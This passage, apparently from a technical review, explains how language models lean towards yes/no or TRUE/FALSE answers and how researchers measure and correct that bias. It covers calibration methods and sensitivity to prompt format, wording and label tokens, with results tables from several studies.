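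|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 2,915 | 2,003 | 1,390 |
| Mistral-Small-24B | 2,704 | 1,306 | 734 |
| Gemma-2-27B | 2,985 | 2,398 | 1,605 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 1,768 | 1,263 | 269 |
| GPT-4o | 2,129 | 1,249 | 1,476 |

Answering "no" to "Do you disagree?" accepts the claim, so the number of "no" answers is better compared with the number of neutral answers that accepted the claim. By that measure, "no" became less common in all five models, which fits a lean towards rejecting the claim better than a lean towards the word "no". Braun instead compared the "no" answers with the neutral answers that rejected the claim, and found an increase in four of the five models. Llama-3.1-8B may also have misread some questions, since it answered "yes" almost as often to "Do you disagree?" as to "Do you agree?".

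The counts also show how answers changed between phrasings, not how far they departed from the correct answers. In the two largest English tasks, about half of the correct answers were positive, yet Llama-3.1-8B answered "yes" to 59 percent of the plain questions and Gemma-2-27B to 71 percent. The neutral phrasing always listed the positive option first, so part of the apparent move towards "no" may be due to the models no longer favouring the first option.

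### Yes and No preferences in logical inference

In newer models, the direction of the lean varies widely. Hasan, Greff and Grissom (2026), in *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators*, tested 29 models on 14,320 questions about what follows from words such as "probably", "might" and "must". If Anna is probably at home, it follows that she might be at home, but not that she is certainly at home. Hasan and colleagues included no solved examples in the prompts and turned off written reasoning where possible.

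They asked about each inference in both an affirmative form, such as "Is it true that...?", and a negated form, such as "Is it false that...?". For a valid inference, the right answer is Yes to the first form and No to the second, and the reverse for an invalid one. Their bias measure is accuracy on questions whose right answer is Yes minus accuracy on questions whose right answer is No. It is 1 for a model that always answers Yes and −1 for one that always answers No.

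The table shows about half of the models. The last column applies the same measure to the affirmative questions alone, using the published accuracies.

| Model | Overall accuracy | Accuracy where Yes is right | Accuracy where No is right | Bias | Bias, affirmative only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 0.6B | .55 | .94 | .10 | +.84 | +.97 |
| DeepSeek-R1 14B | .48 | .90 | .07 | +.82 | +.77 |
| Gemma 3 1B | .54 | .88 | .13 | +.74 | +.87 |
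| Mistral 7B | .54 | .72 | .30 | +.42 | +.53 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | .75 | .74 | .64 | +.10 | +.35 |
| Gemma 3 27B | .65 | .62 | .59 | +.03 | +.20 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | .46 | .49 | .47 | +.03 | −.06 |
| Qwen3 32B | .72 | .59 | .77 | −.17 | −.01 |
| Gemma 4 31B | .82 | .67 | .87 | −.20 | .00 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | .76 | .57 | .82 | −.25 | +.02 |
| gpt-oss-120b | .72 | .53 | .85 | −.32 | −.16 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | .66 | .46 | .80 | −.34 | −.22 |
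| Qwen3 4B | .57 | .27 | .84 | −.57 | −.52 |
| Granite 3.2 8B | .61 | .29 | .89 | −.60 | −.50 |
| Gemma 4 E2B | .59 | .23 | .90 | −.66 | −.54 |

These differences don't show up in overall accuracy. Qwen3 0.6B and Gemma 4 E2B scored 55 and 59 percent, but one nearly always answered Yes and the other usually answered No. Llama 3.1 8B had almost no bias and still performed at about chance. Only 9 of the 29 models scored above 50 percent both where Yes was right and where No was right. In the Qwen and Gemma families, larger models tended to be less biased, though not with every increase in size. Among the DeepSeek-R1 models, larger ones tended to be more biased.

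For some of the best models, the measured bias comes from the negated questions. Opus 4.7 was about equally accurate on valid and invalid inferences when the question was affirmative, but it answered No to about three quarters of the negated questions, whether No was right or wrong. This looks more like trouble with negation than a general preference for No. Sonnet 4.6 clearly leaned towards Yes on affirmative questions, and the negated ones partly hid this.

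### Pairing each statement with its negation

Valid and invalid inferences are different questions, and one kind may simply be harder. A cleaner test compares the scores of a statement and its own negation. Suppose the log-odds score is the sum of a part that depends on the content, which changes sign under negation, and a bias that stays the same. With L for the log-odds score, half the difference gives the content part and half the sum gives the bias:

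```
content = (L(statement) − L(negation)) / 2
bias    = (L(statement) + L(negation)) / 2
```

If "The Atacama Desert is in Chile" scores 2.5 and "The Atacama Desert is not in Chile" scores 1.1, a threshold of 0 labels both TRUE. The true statement scores higher, but the bias towards TRUE (1.8) is larger than the content part (0.7), so both scores are above 0.

The method only works if the model handles "not" correctly. A model that ignores the word gives both sentences the same score, and the formulas count its whole preference as bias. The wording of the negation matters too. Opus 4.7 was right 78 percent of the time when Hasan and colleagues asked "Is it incorrect that...?" or "Is it invalid to conclude that...?", but only 21 percent of the time when they used "not correct" and "not valid", perhaps because "Is it not correct that...?" can sound like a request for agreement. Replacing "Chile"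 with "Kenya" avoids negation, but a model that doesn't know the answer could reasonably give both statements a low score.

In *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment*, Huang (2026) used paired questions to separate several sources of bias in ten Claude, GPT and Gemini models. The questions asked whether the model approved or opposed a course of action in a moral dilemma, so they had no factual answers. Huang also varied which answer came first and, in some prompts, let A and B stand for the two answers. Huang reported each bias on a scale from −1 to 1.

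Claude Sonnet 4.5 without reasoning had a bias of −0.70 towards the word "no" and another of −0.21 towards the option printed last. GPT-5.6-Luna without reasoning had almost no bias between the words "yes" and "no" (−0.03), but with A and B as labels it preferred the affirmative answer by 0.42. A balanced set of yes/no questions would not have revealed this preference, perhaps because a bias against the word "yes" cancelled it.

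The biases were largest on dilemmas where the model had no clear preference, and close to zero where it had one. A model can therefore look unbiased on a set of easy statements even if it would lean heavily towards one answer on harder ones.

### Equal accuracy with and without bias

Signal detection theory, which psychologists developed to study perception, can separate bias from knowledge using only the model's verdicts. *LLMs as Signal Detectors* (Cacioli, 2026) applies it to language models. For TRUE/FALSE prompts, the hit rate H is the share of true statements that the model labels TRUE, and the false-alarm rate F is the share of false statements that it labels TRUE.

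The theory assumes that the scores of true and false statements form two bell curves of equal width. Sensitivity, written d′, is the distance between their centres in standard deviations. The criterion, c, is the position of the threshold relative to the midpoint between the centres. A negative c means a lean towards TRUE. *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety* (2026), which analyses refusals of unsafe requests, uses the standard formulas:

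```
d′ = z(H) − z(F)
c  = −(z(H) + z(F)) / 2
```

The function z converts a proportion into a position on the standard bell curve, so z(0.5) is 0 and z(0.84) is about 1. The next table applies the formulas to two invented models that each judged 100 true and 100 false statements.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| True statements labeled TRUE | 99 | 60 |
| False statements labeled TRUE | 79 | 40 |
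| Accuracy | 60% | 60% |
| Sensitivity, d′ | 1.52 | 0.51 |
| Criterion, c | −1.57 | 0 |
| Accuracy with the threshold at the midpoint | 78% | 60% |

For Model A, z(0.99) is 2.33 and z(0.79) is 0.81, so d′ is 2.33 − 0.81 = 1.52 and c is −(2.33 + 0.81) / 2 = −1.57. Model A separates true from false statements fairly well but labels most statements of both kinds TRUE. Model B has little knowledge and no bias, so moving the threshold would help only Model A.

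On Bhatt and Ivanova's reading questions, the base version of Llama 3.1 8B resembled Model A but leaned towards the opposite answer. Its accuracy was 59 percent, and it gave the same label for 91 percent of the questions. If that label was "No", which the models generally favoured, it must have answered "Yes" to about 18 percent of the questions where "Yes" was right and to almost none where "No" was right. Correcting the bias raised its accuracy to about 88 percent.

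A rate of exactly 0 or 1 makes z infinite. Researchers usually prevent this by adding 0.5 to the number of TRUE verdicts and 1 to the number of statements before calculating each rate. The assumption of equal widths is a bigger problem. Cacioli compared the log-probabilities of right and wrong answers to factual questions in three models and found that the widths differed in all 42 conditions. When they differ, moving the threshold changes the calculated d′ even though the scores stay the same. A researcher who has the scores can avoid the assumption by measuring sensitivity with AUROC, but still needs H and F to see which way the verdicts lean.

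The criterion also depends on the prompt. In *Represented but misread* (2026), models judged whether a person or an AI had written a text, and the prompt stated that either 20 or 80 percent of the texts came from an AI. Raising the stated share moved the criterion towards "AI" in 48 of 72 comparisons, while d′ changed by only 0.14 on average and in no consistent direction. In the other 24 comparisons, the model gave nearly every text the same answer under both prompts.

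## Correcting label bias with thresholds and reference inputs

When a label bias adds the same amount to every log-odds score, a researcher can correct for it by subtracting that amount from the scores or by moving the threshold by the same amount. The right amount is hard to find. Researchers have estimated it from the model's answers to meaningless inputs, from its average answer to real statements, and from how it responds to the examples in the prompt.

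### Contextual calibration

Zhao and colleagues call their method contextual calibration. The researcher keeps the prompt's examples and cue but replaces the test statement with "N/A". This input has no content, so an unbiased model should give the two labels equal probability. The researcher records the two label probabilities, rescaled to sum to 1. For every later statement, the researcher divides each label's probability by the recorded value for that label. The label with the larger result is the verdict.

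With r for the probabilities recorded for "N/A" and L for the log-odds score, the correction for two labels is:

```
corrected odds = (P(TRUE) / r(TRUE)) / (P(FALSE) / r(FALSE))
               = (P(TRUE) / P(FALSE)) / (r(TRUE) / r(FALSE))

corrected L    = L − log(r(TRUE) / r(FALSE))
```

The last term is the same for every statement, so the method subtracts a constant from the log-odds.

Suppose the model gives "N/A" 0.62 for TRUE and 0.38 for FALSE, close to the 61.8 percent for Positive that Zhao and colleagues found with one film-review prompt. It gives a test statement 0.60 for TRUE and 0.40 for FALSE, so the uncorrected verdict is TRUE. Dividing the statement's scores by those for "N/A" gives 0.60 / 0.62 = 0.968 for TRUE and 0.40 / 0.38 = 1.053 for FALSE. Rescaled to sum to 1, these are 0.479 and 0.521, so the verdict changes to FALSE. In log-odds, the score falls from 0.41 to −0.08.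 The correction is equivalent to raising the threshold on the uncorrected normalised score from 0.50 to 0.62.

How much the correction helps depends on the dummy input. With one film-review example in the prompt, GPT-3's accuracy was 66.5 percent without correction. It rose to 69.1 percent with "the" as the dummy input, 74.2 percent with "N/A" and 79.3 percent with a string of random letters. Averaging over "N/A", an empty string and a placeholder for a masked word, as Zhao and colleagues did in their main experiments, gave 79.0 percent.

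### Large gains on some tasks, small ones on True/False questions

Zhao and colleagues report gains of up to 30 percentage points, though some of their results are larger. For example, the correction raised the largest GPT-3 model's accuracy from 22.0 to 59.7 percent when it sorted encyclopedia articles into 14 topics with no examples in the prompt.

RTE is the most relevant of their tasks here. The model reads a passage and decides whether a claim follows from it. The prompt in the paper's appendix puts "True or False?" after the claim, and the label tokens are "True" and "False". The table gives accuracy in percent. For prompts that include examples, this is the average over five sets of examples.

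| Examples | GPT-3 175B, before | GPT-3 175B, after | GPT-3 2.7B, before | GPT-3 2.7B, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 57.8 | 57.8 | 44.8 | 49.5 |
| 1 | 62.9 | 62.8 | 49.6 | 50.4 |
| 4 | 58.7 | 60.4 | 44.0 | 54.5 |
| 8 | 66.2 | 65.5 | 49.2 | 54.8 |

The correction barely changed the larger model's average accuracy, but with four examples it cut the standard deviation across sets of examples from 11.9 to 8.1 points. The smaller model's accuracy rose by up to 10.5 points but stayed close to chance.

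Accuracy alone doesn't explain why the gains were so small. The larger model may have had little bias on this task, "N/A" may have given a poor estimate of the bias, or the scores may have ranked true and false claims badly. AUROC would help identify poor ranking.

### Dummy inputs that are not neutral

"N/A" may be a poor reference for judgments of truth in particular. A model could reasonably label it FALSE because it isn't a true statement. Song and colleagues also found that models preferred "No" most strongly when they lacked relevant knowledge, so "N/A" may produce a stronger lean towards FALSE than familiar statements do. Subtracting that lean would shift the scores for familiar statements too far towards TRUE.

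*Batch Calibration* (Zhou, Wan and colleagues, 2023) describes a similar failure on QNLI, a task of judging whether a sentence answers a question. When both are "N/A", they match, and the model leans towards predicting that the sentence answers the question. Contextual calibration cut the accuracy of PaLM 2-S, a small version of a 2023 Google model, from 81.2 to 56.9 percent.

Fei, Hou and colleagues (2023), in *Mitigating Label Biases for In-context Learning*, found that "N/A" also gave a biased reference for film and product reviews. Their alternative, domain-context calibration, uses random words from the dataset. The researcher pools the words of the unlabeled test items, draws as many words as an average item contains, and records the label probabilities for this jumbled text. Repeating this 20 times and averaging gives the reference:

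```
r(label) = average of P(label | random text) over 20 random texts
```

The researcher then divides by r as before. The words come from the dataset because its vocabulary can itself bias the model toward a label. On a set of tweets labeled "hate" or "neutral", GPT-J favoured neither label when given random English words, but it gave "hate" a probability of 0.95 when given random words from the tweets.

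Fei and colleagues tested GPT-J on 24 datasets with eight examples in each prompt. They measured macro-F1, which averages a score for each label based on the share of that label's items the model finds and the share of the model's uses of the label that are correct. The mean was about 49 without correction, 50 with contextual calibration and 59 with a correction based on random words from the dataset.

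RTE again had the labels "True" and "False". GPT-J scored 43.1 without correction, 37.8 with contextual calibration and 50.3 with domain-context calibration. GPT-3, the larger model, scored 61.8, 65.8 and 64.5 in the same order, so the random words used in domain-context calibration had no advantage there over the "N/A" used in contextual calibration.

The method assumes that jumbled words keep the subject matter of the dataset but give no reason to prefer either label. This is plausible for topics or sentiment but less safe for truth, because a model might label "Chile the Danube in is" FALSE just for being nonsense.

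### Averaging over real statements

Batch calibration needs no dummy input. The researcher runs the model on a set of unlabeled statements and subtracts each label's average log-probability from that label's score. With two labels, this means subtracting the average log-odds:

```
corrected L(s) = L(s) − average of L over all the statements
```

Zhou and colleagues compared the methods on 13 tasks with one example per label. In one of the tasks, WiC, the model judges whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences, and the labels are "true" and "false". The table gives accuracy in percent.

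| Correction | PaLM 2-S, all tasks | PaLM 2-L, all tasks | PaLM 2-S, WiC | PaLM 2-L, WiC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 66.2 | 75.2 | 50.7 | 51.4 |
| Contextual | 62.4 | 77.8 | 50.6 | 55.6 |
| Domain-context | 65.0 | 76.9 | 50.0 | 54.7 |
| Batch | 74.4 | 81.1 | 61.1 | 64.8 |

On WiC, both models scored near chance until batch calibration raised their accuracy by 10 points or more. On RTE with "true" and "false" as labels, batch calibration raised PaLM 2-S's accuracy from 76.9 to 83.4 percent. About ten unlabeled items gave most of the benefit.

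The method assumes that the set contains about as many true statements as false ones. If most are true, the average score is high partly because the model is right about them, and the correction removes some of that knowledge along with the bias. Batch calibration lowered the accuracy of PaLM 2-L on two sets of possible paraphrases, from 73.2 to 70.4 percent on MRPC and from 82.6 to 79.6 percent on QQP. This may be partly because neither set has equal numbers of the two labels.

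Bhatt and Ivanova avoid this problem by taking the averages from a separate sample with equal numbers of each label. This requires some labeled questions, but 100 were generally enough. For the base version of Llama 3.1 8B, their method raised accuracy on yes/no reading questions by 28.9 points, compared with 26.5 for batch calibration and 11.8 for contextual calibration. On the other three sets of yes/no questions, the three methods were within 2 points of each other. The instruction-tuned version had less bias to remove, and its accuracy changed by −0.7 to +5.8 points.

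A constant estimated in one setting rarely works in another. Bhatt and Ivanova counted a transfer as successful if it kept at least 80 percent of both the reduction in bias and the gain in accuracy. Only 22 percent of transfers between datasets succeeded, and only about 10 percent of those between models or between prompt formats did. A researcher who changes the dataset, model or prompt format should estimate the constant again.

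### The median threshold and its cost

A median threshold, which Marks and Tegmark used for their few-shot baseline, is less affected by extreme scores than an average is. But it marks half the statements TRUE regardless of how many are true.

Suppose 80 of 100 statements are true and the model ranks every true statement above every false one. A median threshold marks the top 50 TRUE, all correctly, and the other 50 FALSE, though only 20 of those are false. Accuracy is 70 percent despite the perfect ranking, while answering TRUE every time would have scored 80 percent. In general, a median threshold applied to a perfect ranking loses one percentage point of accuracy for each percentage point between the share of true statements and 50 percent.

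An average is less rigid but has the same weakness. In the next example, the log-odds scores are normally distributed with a mean of 3 for true statements and −1 for false ones, both with a standard deviation of 1. Without bias, the means would be 2 and −2, so the bias towards TRUE is 1.

| Threshold | Value, 50% true | Accuracy, 50% true | Value, 80% true | Accuracy, 80% true |
|---|---|---|---|---|
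| No correction | 0 | 92% | 0 | 97% |
| Average of all scores | 1.0 | 98% | 2.2 | 83% |
| Median of all scores | 1.0 | 98% | 2.7 | 70% |
| Average of a separate balanced sample | 1.0 | 98% | 1.0 | 98% |

Every correction estimates the bias exactly when half the statements are true. When 80 percent are true, using the average or median score overcorrects and gives worse results than leaving the scores alone. A threshold set on a balanced sample still works, because it doesn't depend on the share of true statements in the test set.

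Researchers who write their own test statements can pair each true statement with a false version, so that exactly half are true. If they know that a different share is true, they can mark that share TRUE instead of half. They can do neither with statements collected from elsewhere or written by a model unless someone labels a sample first.

### Surprise calibration for examples that change

Some systems choose new examples for every test item, usually ones that resemble it. The bias can then differ between items, so a single constant no longer corrects it for all of them. *Towards Universal Calibration for In-Context Classification* (2026) warns that, with such examples, subtracting the estimated bias can lower the model's confidence in the correct label and reduce accuracy. One likely reason is that the labels of similar examples are partly evidence about the test item's label. If the statements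 most like the test statement are all true, a lean towards TRUE may be justified.

Tan, Hou and colleagues (2025), in *Surprise Calibration for Better In-Context Learning*, estimate the bias from the examples themselves. As the model reads the prompt, it assigns a probability to each example's label just before that label appears. The surprise is the negative logarithm of this probability:

```
surprise = −log P(label | the example's text and all earlier examples)
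```

When an example's label is TRUE, the surprise is 1.61 if the model gave TRUE a probability of 0.2, but only 0.11 if it gave TRUE a probability of 0.9. On four datasets, Tan and colleagues found that adding an example with a more surprising label shifted the model's predictions further towards that label.

For each example, they record the surprise of the correct label as a positive number and the log-probability of the other label, which is negative. A small neural network reads these numbers in order and produces an adjustment, a, for each label:

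```
corrected L = L + a(TRUE) − a(FALSE)
```

Tan and colleagues train this network on labeled items from the same task, so the method assumes that surprise and bias are related in the same way in the training and test items. They compared it with other corrections on eight datasets, with three similar examples in each prompt. The table gives average accuracy in percent.

| Correction | Qwen2.5-3B | Qwen2.5-7B |
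|---|---|---|
| None | 74.1 | 77.4 |
| Contextual, with a new reference for each prompt | 72.8 | 78.2 |
| Batch | 76.5 | 78.8 |
| Linear probe calibration | 76.8 | 79.6 |
| Surprise | 78.7 | 81.0 |

Linear probe calibration also learns from labeled data, so access to labels doesn't explain all of surprise calibration's lead. The lead disappears on WiC, the only one of the eight datasets with "true" and "false" as labels. There, surprise calibration added 1.2 points for the 3-billion-parameter model, compared with 2.5 for batch calibration. For the larger model, it added 0.1 points, compared with 0.6.

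### Errors that no constant can repair

Subtracting the same constant from every score keeps the scores in the same order, so it leaves AUROC unchanged and can't fix a poor ranking. Suppose two true statements score 2.0 and 0.5, and two false ones score 1.0 and −1.0. One false statement scores higher than a true one, so AUROC is 0.75, and no threshold classifies more than three of the four statements correctly.

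When a researcher pools scores from several prompts, subtracting each prompt's constant from its scores can raise the pooled AUROC. Surprise calibration can also change how items rank, because its adjustment varies with the examples chosen for each item.

Guo and Yuan (2026) show in *Label Collapse in Diffusion Language Model In-Context Learning* how balanced verdicts can still be wrong. They had five models with 8 or 9 billion parameters classify sentences using 20 pairs of label words. Three of the models were diffusion models, which fill in masked words over several steps instead of writing from left to right. Each prompt had four examples of each label. With "true" and "false" as the labels, iLLaDA never answered "true" on 200 test sentences, while LLaDA-8B-Instruct answered "true" 96 percent of the time.

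Guo and Yuan call a result collapsed if at least 80 percent of the answers use the same label and accuracy is near chance. Of 86 combinations of model and label pair, 45 collapsed. Contextual calibration repaired 16 of them. Batch calibration rebalanced the answers in all 45 but restored accuracy in only 36. In the other nine, the scores held no information about the sentences once the bias was removed.

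### A test on extreme imbalance

In *TriCalRAG*, Patel, Mohanty and Chaudhary (2026) tested whether contextual and batch calibration could correct very lopsided answers on a practical task. Qwen2.5-14B and Mistral-Small-22B classified sets of five lines from a computer system's log as anomalous or not. Each of the four datasets had 150 items, half of them anomalous, so the assumption of balanced classes held.

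Each prompt had no examples, two fixed examples, or three labeled examples retrieved for their similarity to the test item. Two models, four datasets and three kinds of prompt make 24 configurations. Patel and colleagues read the probability that the anomaly label was "true" and called a configuration degenerate if it marked fewer than 15 percent or more than 85 percent of the items anomalous. The table counts the degenerate configurations.

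| Prompt | No correction | Contextual | Batch |
|---|---|---|---|
| No examples | 5 of 8 | 3 of 8 | 6 of 8 |
| Two fixed examples | 6 of 8 | 5 of 8 | 6 of 8 |
| Three retrieved examples | 0 of 8 | 2 of 8 | 0 of 8 |
| **Total** | **11 of 24** | **10 of 24** | **12 of 24** |

Neither correction changed the total much. Contextual calibration created two degenerate configurations among the prompts with retrieved examples, which fits the warning about subtracting bias when examples resemble the test item. The retrieved examples prevented extreme imbalance without any correction. Patel and colleagues suggest that the examples did this by giving the model information about the particular item, whereas the corrections apply the same change to every item.

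The failure of batch calibration is surprising because it balanced every collapsed result in Guo and Yuan's experiment. Skewed scores could explain the failure. If 90 items score 1 and ten score −8, the average is 0.1, and a threshold there still marks 90 percent of the items anomalous. Apart from ties, a median threshold would have marked half the items anomalous in every configuration, but it would have done the same with random scores.

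## Sensitivity to wording, layout and the spelling of the labels

Bhatt and Ivanova found that a bias correction estimated with one prompt format rarely works with another, so the format must affect the scores. A researcher testing whether a model judges "Copper conducts electricity" true has to choose a prompt layout, a wording for the statement and which tokens count as the answer. Each choice can change the verdict even though the fact stays the same.

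### Layout

The two versions below contain the same example.

```
Statement: Copper conducts electricity.
Label: TRUE

STATEMENT - Copper conducts electricity. || LABEL - TRUE
```

Sclar, Choi and colleagues (2023), in *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design*, measured how much differences in prompt format matter. They wrote rules that generate formats by varying the separator after a field name, the spacing between fields, the capitalization and the numbering of options, while keeping the instructions, the examples and their order the same. They tried ten random formats on each of 53 classification and multiple-choice tasks, with LLaMA-2 and Falcon models.

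Their main measure is the spread, the accuracy of the best format minus that of the worst. The median spread was 7.5 percentage points, but it exceeded 70 on several tasks. On one task with four possible labels, replacing the colons after "passage" and "answer" with spaces raised LLaMA-2-7B's accuracy from 4.3 to 82.6 percent. Guessing would have scored about 25 percent, so the colons must have caused a systematic error, such as a strong label bias.

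Some of the median spread may be noise. With 1,000 items per task, ten formats that changed answers at random, without being better or worse overall, could produce an average spread of up to about 5 points. But noise can't explain the larger spreads, and a fifth of the tasks had a spread of at least 15 points in every LLaMA-2 setting.

Larger models, more examples and instruction tuning did not remove the sensitivity to format. Changing the format could also change which of two models scored higher. When either LLaMA-2-13B or LLaMA-2-70B led by at least 2 points with one format, the other led by at least 2 points with a different format about 14 percent of the time.

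The size of the effect also depended on the scoring method. Sclar and colleagues changed one element of a format at a time. When they scored answers by comparing the probabilities of the permitted answers, 11 percent of the changes moved accuracy by at least 5 points. When they scored by whether the model's written output began with the correct answer, 24 percent did.

### Newer models and the role of scoring

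In *Flaw or Artifact?*, Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) argue that most of the sensitivity comes from the scoring. They tested seven instruction-tuned models with 12 templates that varied the wording of the instructions and the requested answer format. For the open models, they scored multiple-choice questions once by the probabilities of the options and once by having Gemini 2.0 Flash compare the model's written answer with the correct one.

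On ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, Gemma-2-9B's accuracy ranged from 25 to 90 percent across prompt templates when answers were scored by option probabilities, with a standard deviation of 28 points. With Gemini as the judge, the standard deviation was 0.5 points. The rankings of the four open models were also much more consistent across templates, with the average rank correlation rising from 0.30 to 0.92.

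The result suggests that these models can answer more reliably than their option probabilities indicate. Few-shot TRUE/FALSE prompting relies on the same kind of scoring, so it may also underestimate them. Using a judge to assess written answers is less useful for a base model, which may never write a clear answer.

Average accuracy can also hide changes in individual answers. Hua and colleagues had people check one model's answers to 50 questions from each of six datasets, with all 12 templates. The model was right with every template or wrong with every template on 86 percent of the ARC-Challenge questions, but on only 52 percent of those in GPQA Diamond, a set of very hard science questions. A stable average is therefore not enough to show whether a model judges one particular statement true.

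Later work still finds this sensitivity. *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions* (2026) compares 50 open models using five templates that differ only in letter case, separators and option markers. It measures how much the combined effects of groups of input words change between templates, which can reveal a change even when the answer stays the same.

*Understanding the Prompt Sensitivity* (2026) offers a partial explanation. Two prompts with the same meaning produce different activations. The answer's log-probability can change by at most the distance between those activations multiplied by how strongly the log-probability responds to them. In later layers the response weakens but the distance grows, so this limit never gets close to zero. The limit therefore allows large changes but doesn't prove that they occur.

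A setting in the chat template can matter more than the visible text. Yeom and colleagues read P(True) from Qwen3-8B with its thinking mode off and then on, without letting it write any reasoning in either case. Switching the mode on cut AUROC from 0.862 to 0.572, perhaps because the template made reasoning more likely than a label as the next output. Calibration error improved from 0.236 to 0.143 because the median score fell from 1.000 to 0.516, close to the overall success rate of about half, and not because the model judged the answers better.

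Finding a good template on one model and using it for all the others doesn't solve the problem. In the experiments in *Prompt-agnostic Language Models* (2026) that trained models on a single template per dataset, the best template was the same across models for only about 30 percent of the datasets.

### Wording of the statement

In *LLM Knowledge is Brittle*, Haller, Ibrahim and colleagues altered the test statements themselves in five ways. They used Azaria and Mitchell's statements and three sets of questions with proposed answers.

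| Alteration | What changed |
|---|---|
| Typos | One to five random character insertions, deletions or substitutions |
| Stray punctuation | An extra symbol every 25, 20, 15, 10 or 5 characters |
| Negation | The statement became its opposite, which reversed its truth value |
| "Yoda" word order | The clauses changed places, as in "Much to learn, you still have" |
| Translation | Machine translation into French or Spanish |

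They measured how unusual each altered dataset was by its average perplexity. For a statement of N tokens, this is:

```
perplexity = exp(−(1/N) × sum of log P(token | earlier tokens))
```

A perplexity of 10 means that the model was, on average, as uncertain about each token as if it were choosing among ten equally likely ones. Haller and colleagues fitted a line to AUROC against average perplexity. A steeper downward slope means that the scores' ability to separate true statements from false ones fell faster as the text became harder for the model to predict.

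For Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a six-example prompt and two kinds of probe all separated Azaria and Mitchell's original statements well. The table gives the slopes on altered versions of these statements for seven of the ten models.

| Model | Six-example prompt | Neural network probe | Linear probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B Instruct | −0.19 | −0.17 | −0.11 |
| Llama 3.2 3B Instruct | −0.71 | −0.45 | −0.49 |
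| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | −0.64 | −0.43 | −0.46 |
| Llama 3.1 70B Instruct | −0.37 | −1.53 | −0.98 |
| OLMo 7B Base | −0.07 | −1.45 | −0.79 |
| OLMo 7B Instruct | −0.54 | −1.37 | −0.84 |
| OLMo 2 13B Instruct | −0.70 | −0.62 | −0.69 |

The prompt degraded faster than either probe for the 8-billion-parameter Llama, but not for every model. Its slope was steeper than the neural network probe's in six of the ten models, mostly by small margins, and shallower in the other four, by large margins.

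A shallow slope can also be misleading. Llama 3.2 1B had a slope of only −0.12 with the prompt, but its AUROC started close to chance and so had little room to fall. Comparing slopes between models is also risky because each model's slope is calculated from its own perplexities. A model that assigns much higher perplexity to the altered text can have a shallower slope for the same loss of AUROC.

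The comparison slightly favors the probes, because Haller and colleagues trained new ones on each altered dataset. The probes could therefore adapt to the new wording, while the prompt had only its six examples. This may explain why negation noticeably lowered the prompt's AUROC but left that of both probes unchanged. Translation had only a small effect on perplexity, but it hurt the neural network probe more than that effect would suggest.

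Haller and colleagues conclude that models' knowledge is itself shallow and depends on how closely a statement resembles their training data. They found a similar decline when they kept only the exam questions that the model had answered correctly in a standard test. With the six-example prompt, the slope was −0.67 on those questions and −0.59 on the full set.

The evidence fits this conclusion, but other explanations are possible. A model might know a fact and still fail to recognise a misspelled name. A typo could also change what a statement claims, for example by turning an atomic number of 1 into 11. The paper notes that users don't normally write text with stray punctuation every few characters. Careful paraphrases would test knowledge better, but they are hard to produce automatically without changing the meaning.

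### Which tokens count as the answer

Capitals and spaces count as characters in a tokenizer's vocabulary, so "true", "True" and " True" with a leading space are separate entries, each with its own logit. Some forms have no entry. If "TRUE" is missing, the tokenizer splits it into pieces such as "TR" and "UE", and the first piece could also begin a different word.

Ahmad and colleagues used this template, shown here with an invented statement:

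```
Given the following statement, answer if it is True or False.

Statement: Copper conducts electricity.
Answer:
```

They gave the prompt to instruction-tuned models as plain text, without a chat template, and read the logits straight after "Answer:". For each label they listed five forms, three with a leading space (lower case, capitalised and all capitals) and two without (lower case and capitalised). They dropped any form that the model's tokenizer splits into several tokens, because it has no single logit to read. The remaining forms differ between models, so they recorded the list for every run.

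They averaged the logits of the forms that passed the filter, which keeps the scale comparable when one label has more forms than the other. The filter can still introduce a bias. If a tokenizer has a single token for " TRUE" but splits " FALSE", only the TRUE average includes an all-capitals form, which the model may rarely use. Dropping both forms in a pair when either fails the filter would avoid this.

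Two other studies combine the forms differently. *alkhder at ImageEval 2026 Shared Tasks* sums the probabilities of five forms per label, while Yeom and colleagues take the highest logit among four. The methods can give different results.

| Form, with a leading space | Probability for TRUE | Probability for FALSE |
|---|---|---|
| Capitalised | 0.20 | 0.25 |
| Lower case | 0.18 | 0.04 |
| All capitals | 0.02 | 0.01 |
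| **Sum** | **0.40** | **0.30** |
| **Largest** | **0.20** | **0.25** |

Summing the probabilities of each label's spellings gives the verdict TRUE, with a log-odds score of log(0.40 / 0.30) = 0.29. Using only the most probable spelling of each label gives FALSE, with a score of log(0.20 / 0.25) = −0.22. The verdicts differ because the model assigns more total probability to TRUE but splits it between two spellings.

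Averaging the logits also gives TRUE here, with a score of 0.66, but the average depends heavily on rare forms. If the probability of " TRUE" fell from 0.02 to 0.001, the averaged score would drop to −0.34 and the verdict would change to FALSE. The summed probability for TRUE would fall only from 0.40 to 0.381.

Summing the probabilities of a label's spellings is the better way to measure which answer the model favours, since every spelling of a label means the same thing. The largest logit identifies the single most likely label token. With n spellings per label, the two log-odds scores differ by at most log n, or 1.10 for three spellings, so the choice matters only for statements near the threshold.

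### The language of the instruction

Yeom and colleagues asked ten models to judge their own answers with instructions in English, French, Chinese, Japanese, Korean and Hindi. The question and the answer stayed the same, so only the confidence scores could change. On average, AUROC differed between instruction languages by at most 0.02, and calibration error differed by up to 0.04. French instructions gave the lowest calibration error on all three sets of questions.

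Individual scores varied much more. One model correctly answered, in French, that the Great Fire of London took place in September 1666. P(True) for this answer was 1.00 with English or French instructions, 0.18 with Korean, 0.03 with Japanese, 0.0001 with Chinese and 0.00000003 with Hindi. This was the widest range among 109 answers that Yeom and colleagues compared.

They kept the labels "True" and "False" in English throughout because both words are single tokens in all ten tokenizers. With French, Japanese, Korean and Hindi labels, at least eight of the tokenizers split one or both words. The first token would then be a fragment of the word, and for French it was a single letter in nine tokenizers. English labels avoid this but mix two languages in one prompt, which may have caused some of the differences between instruction languages.

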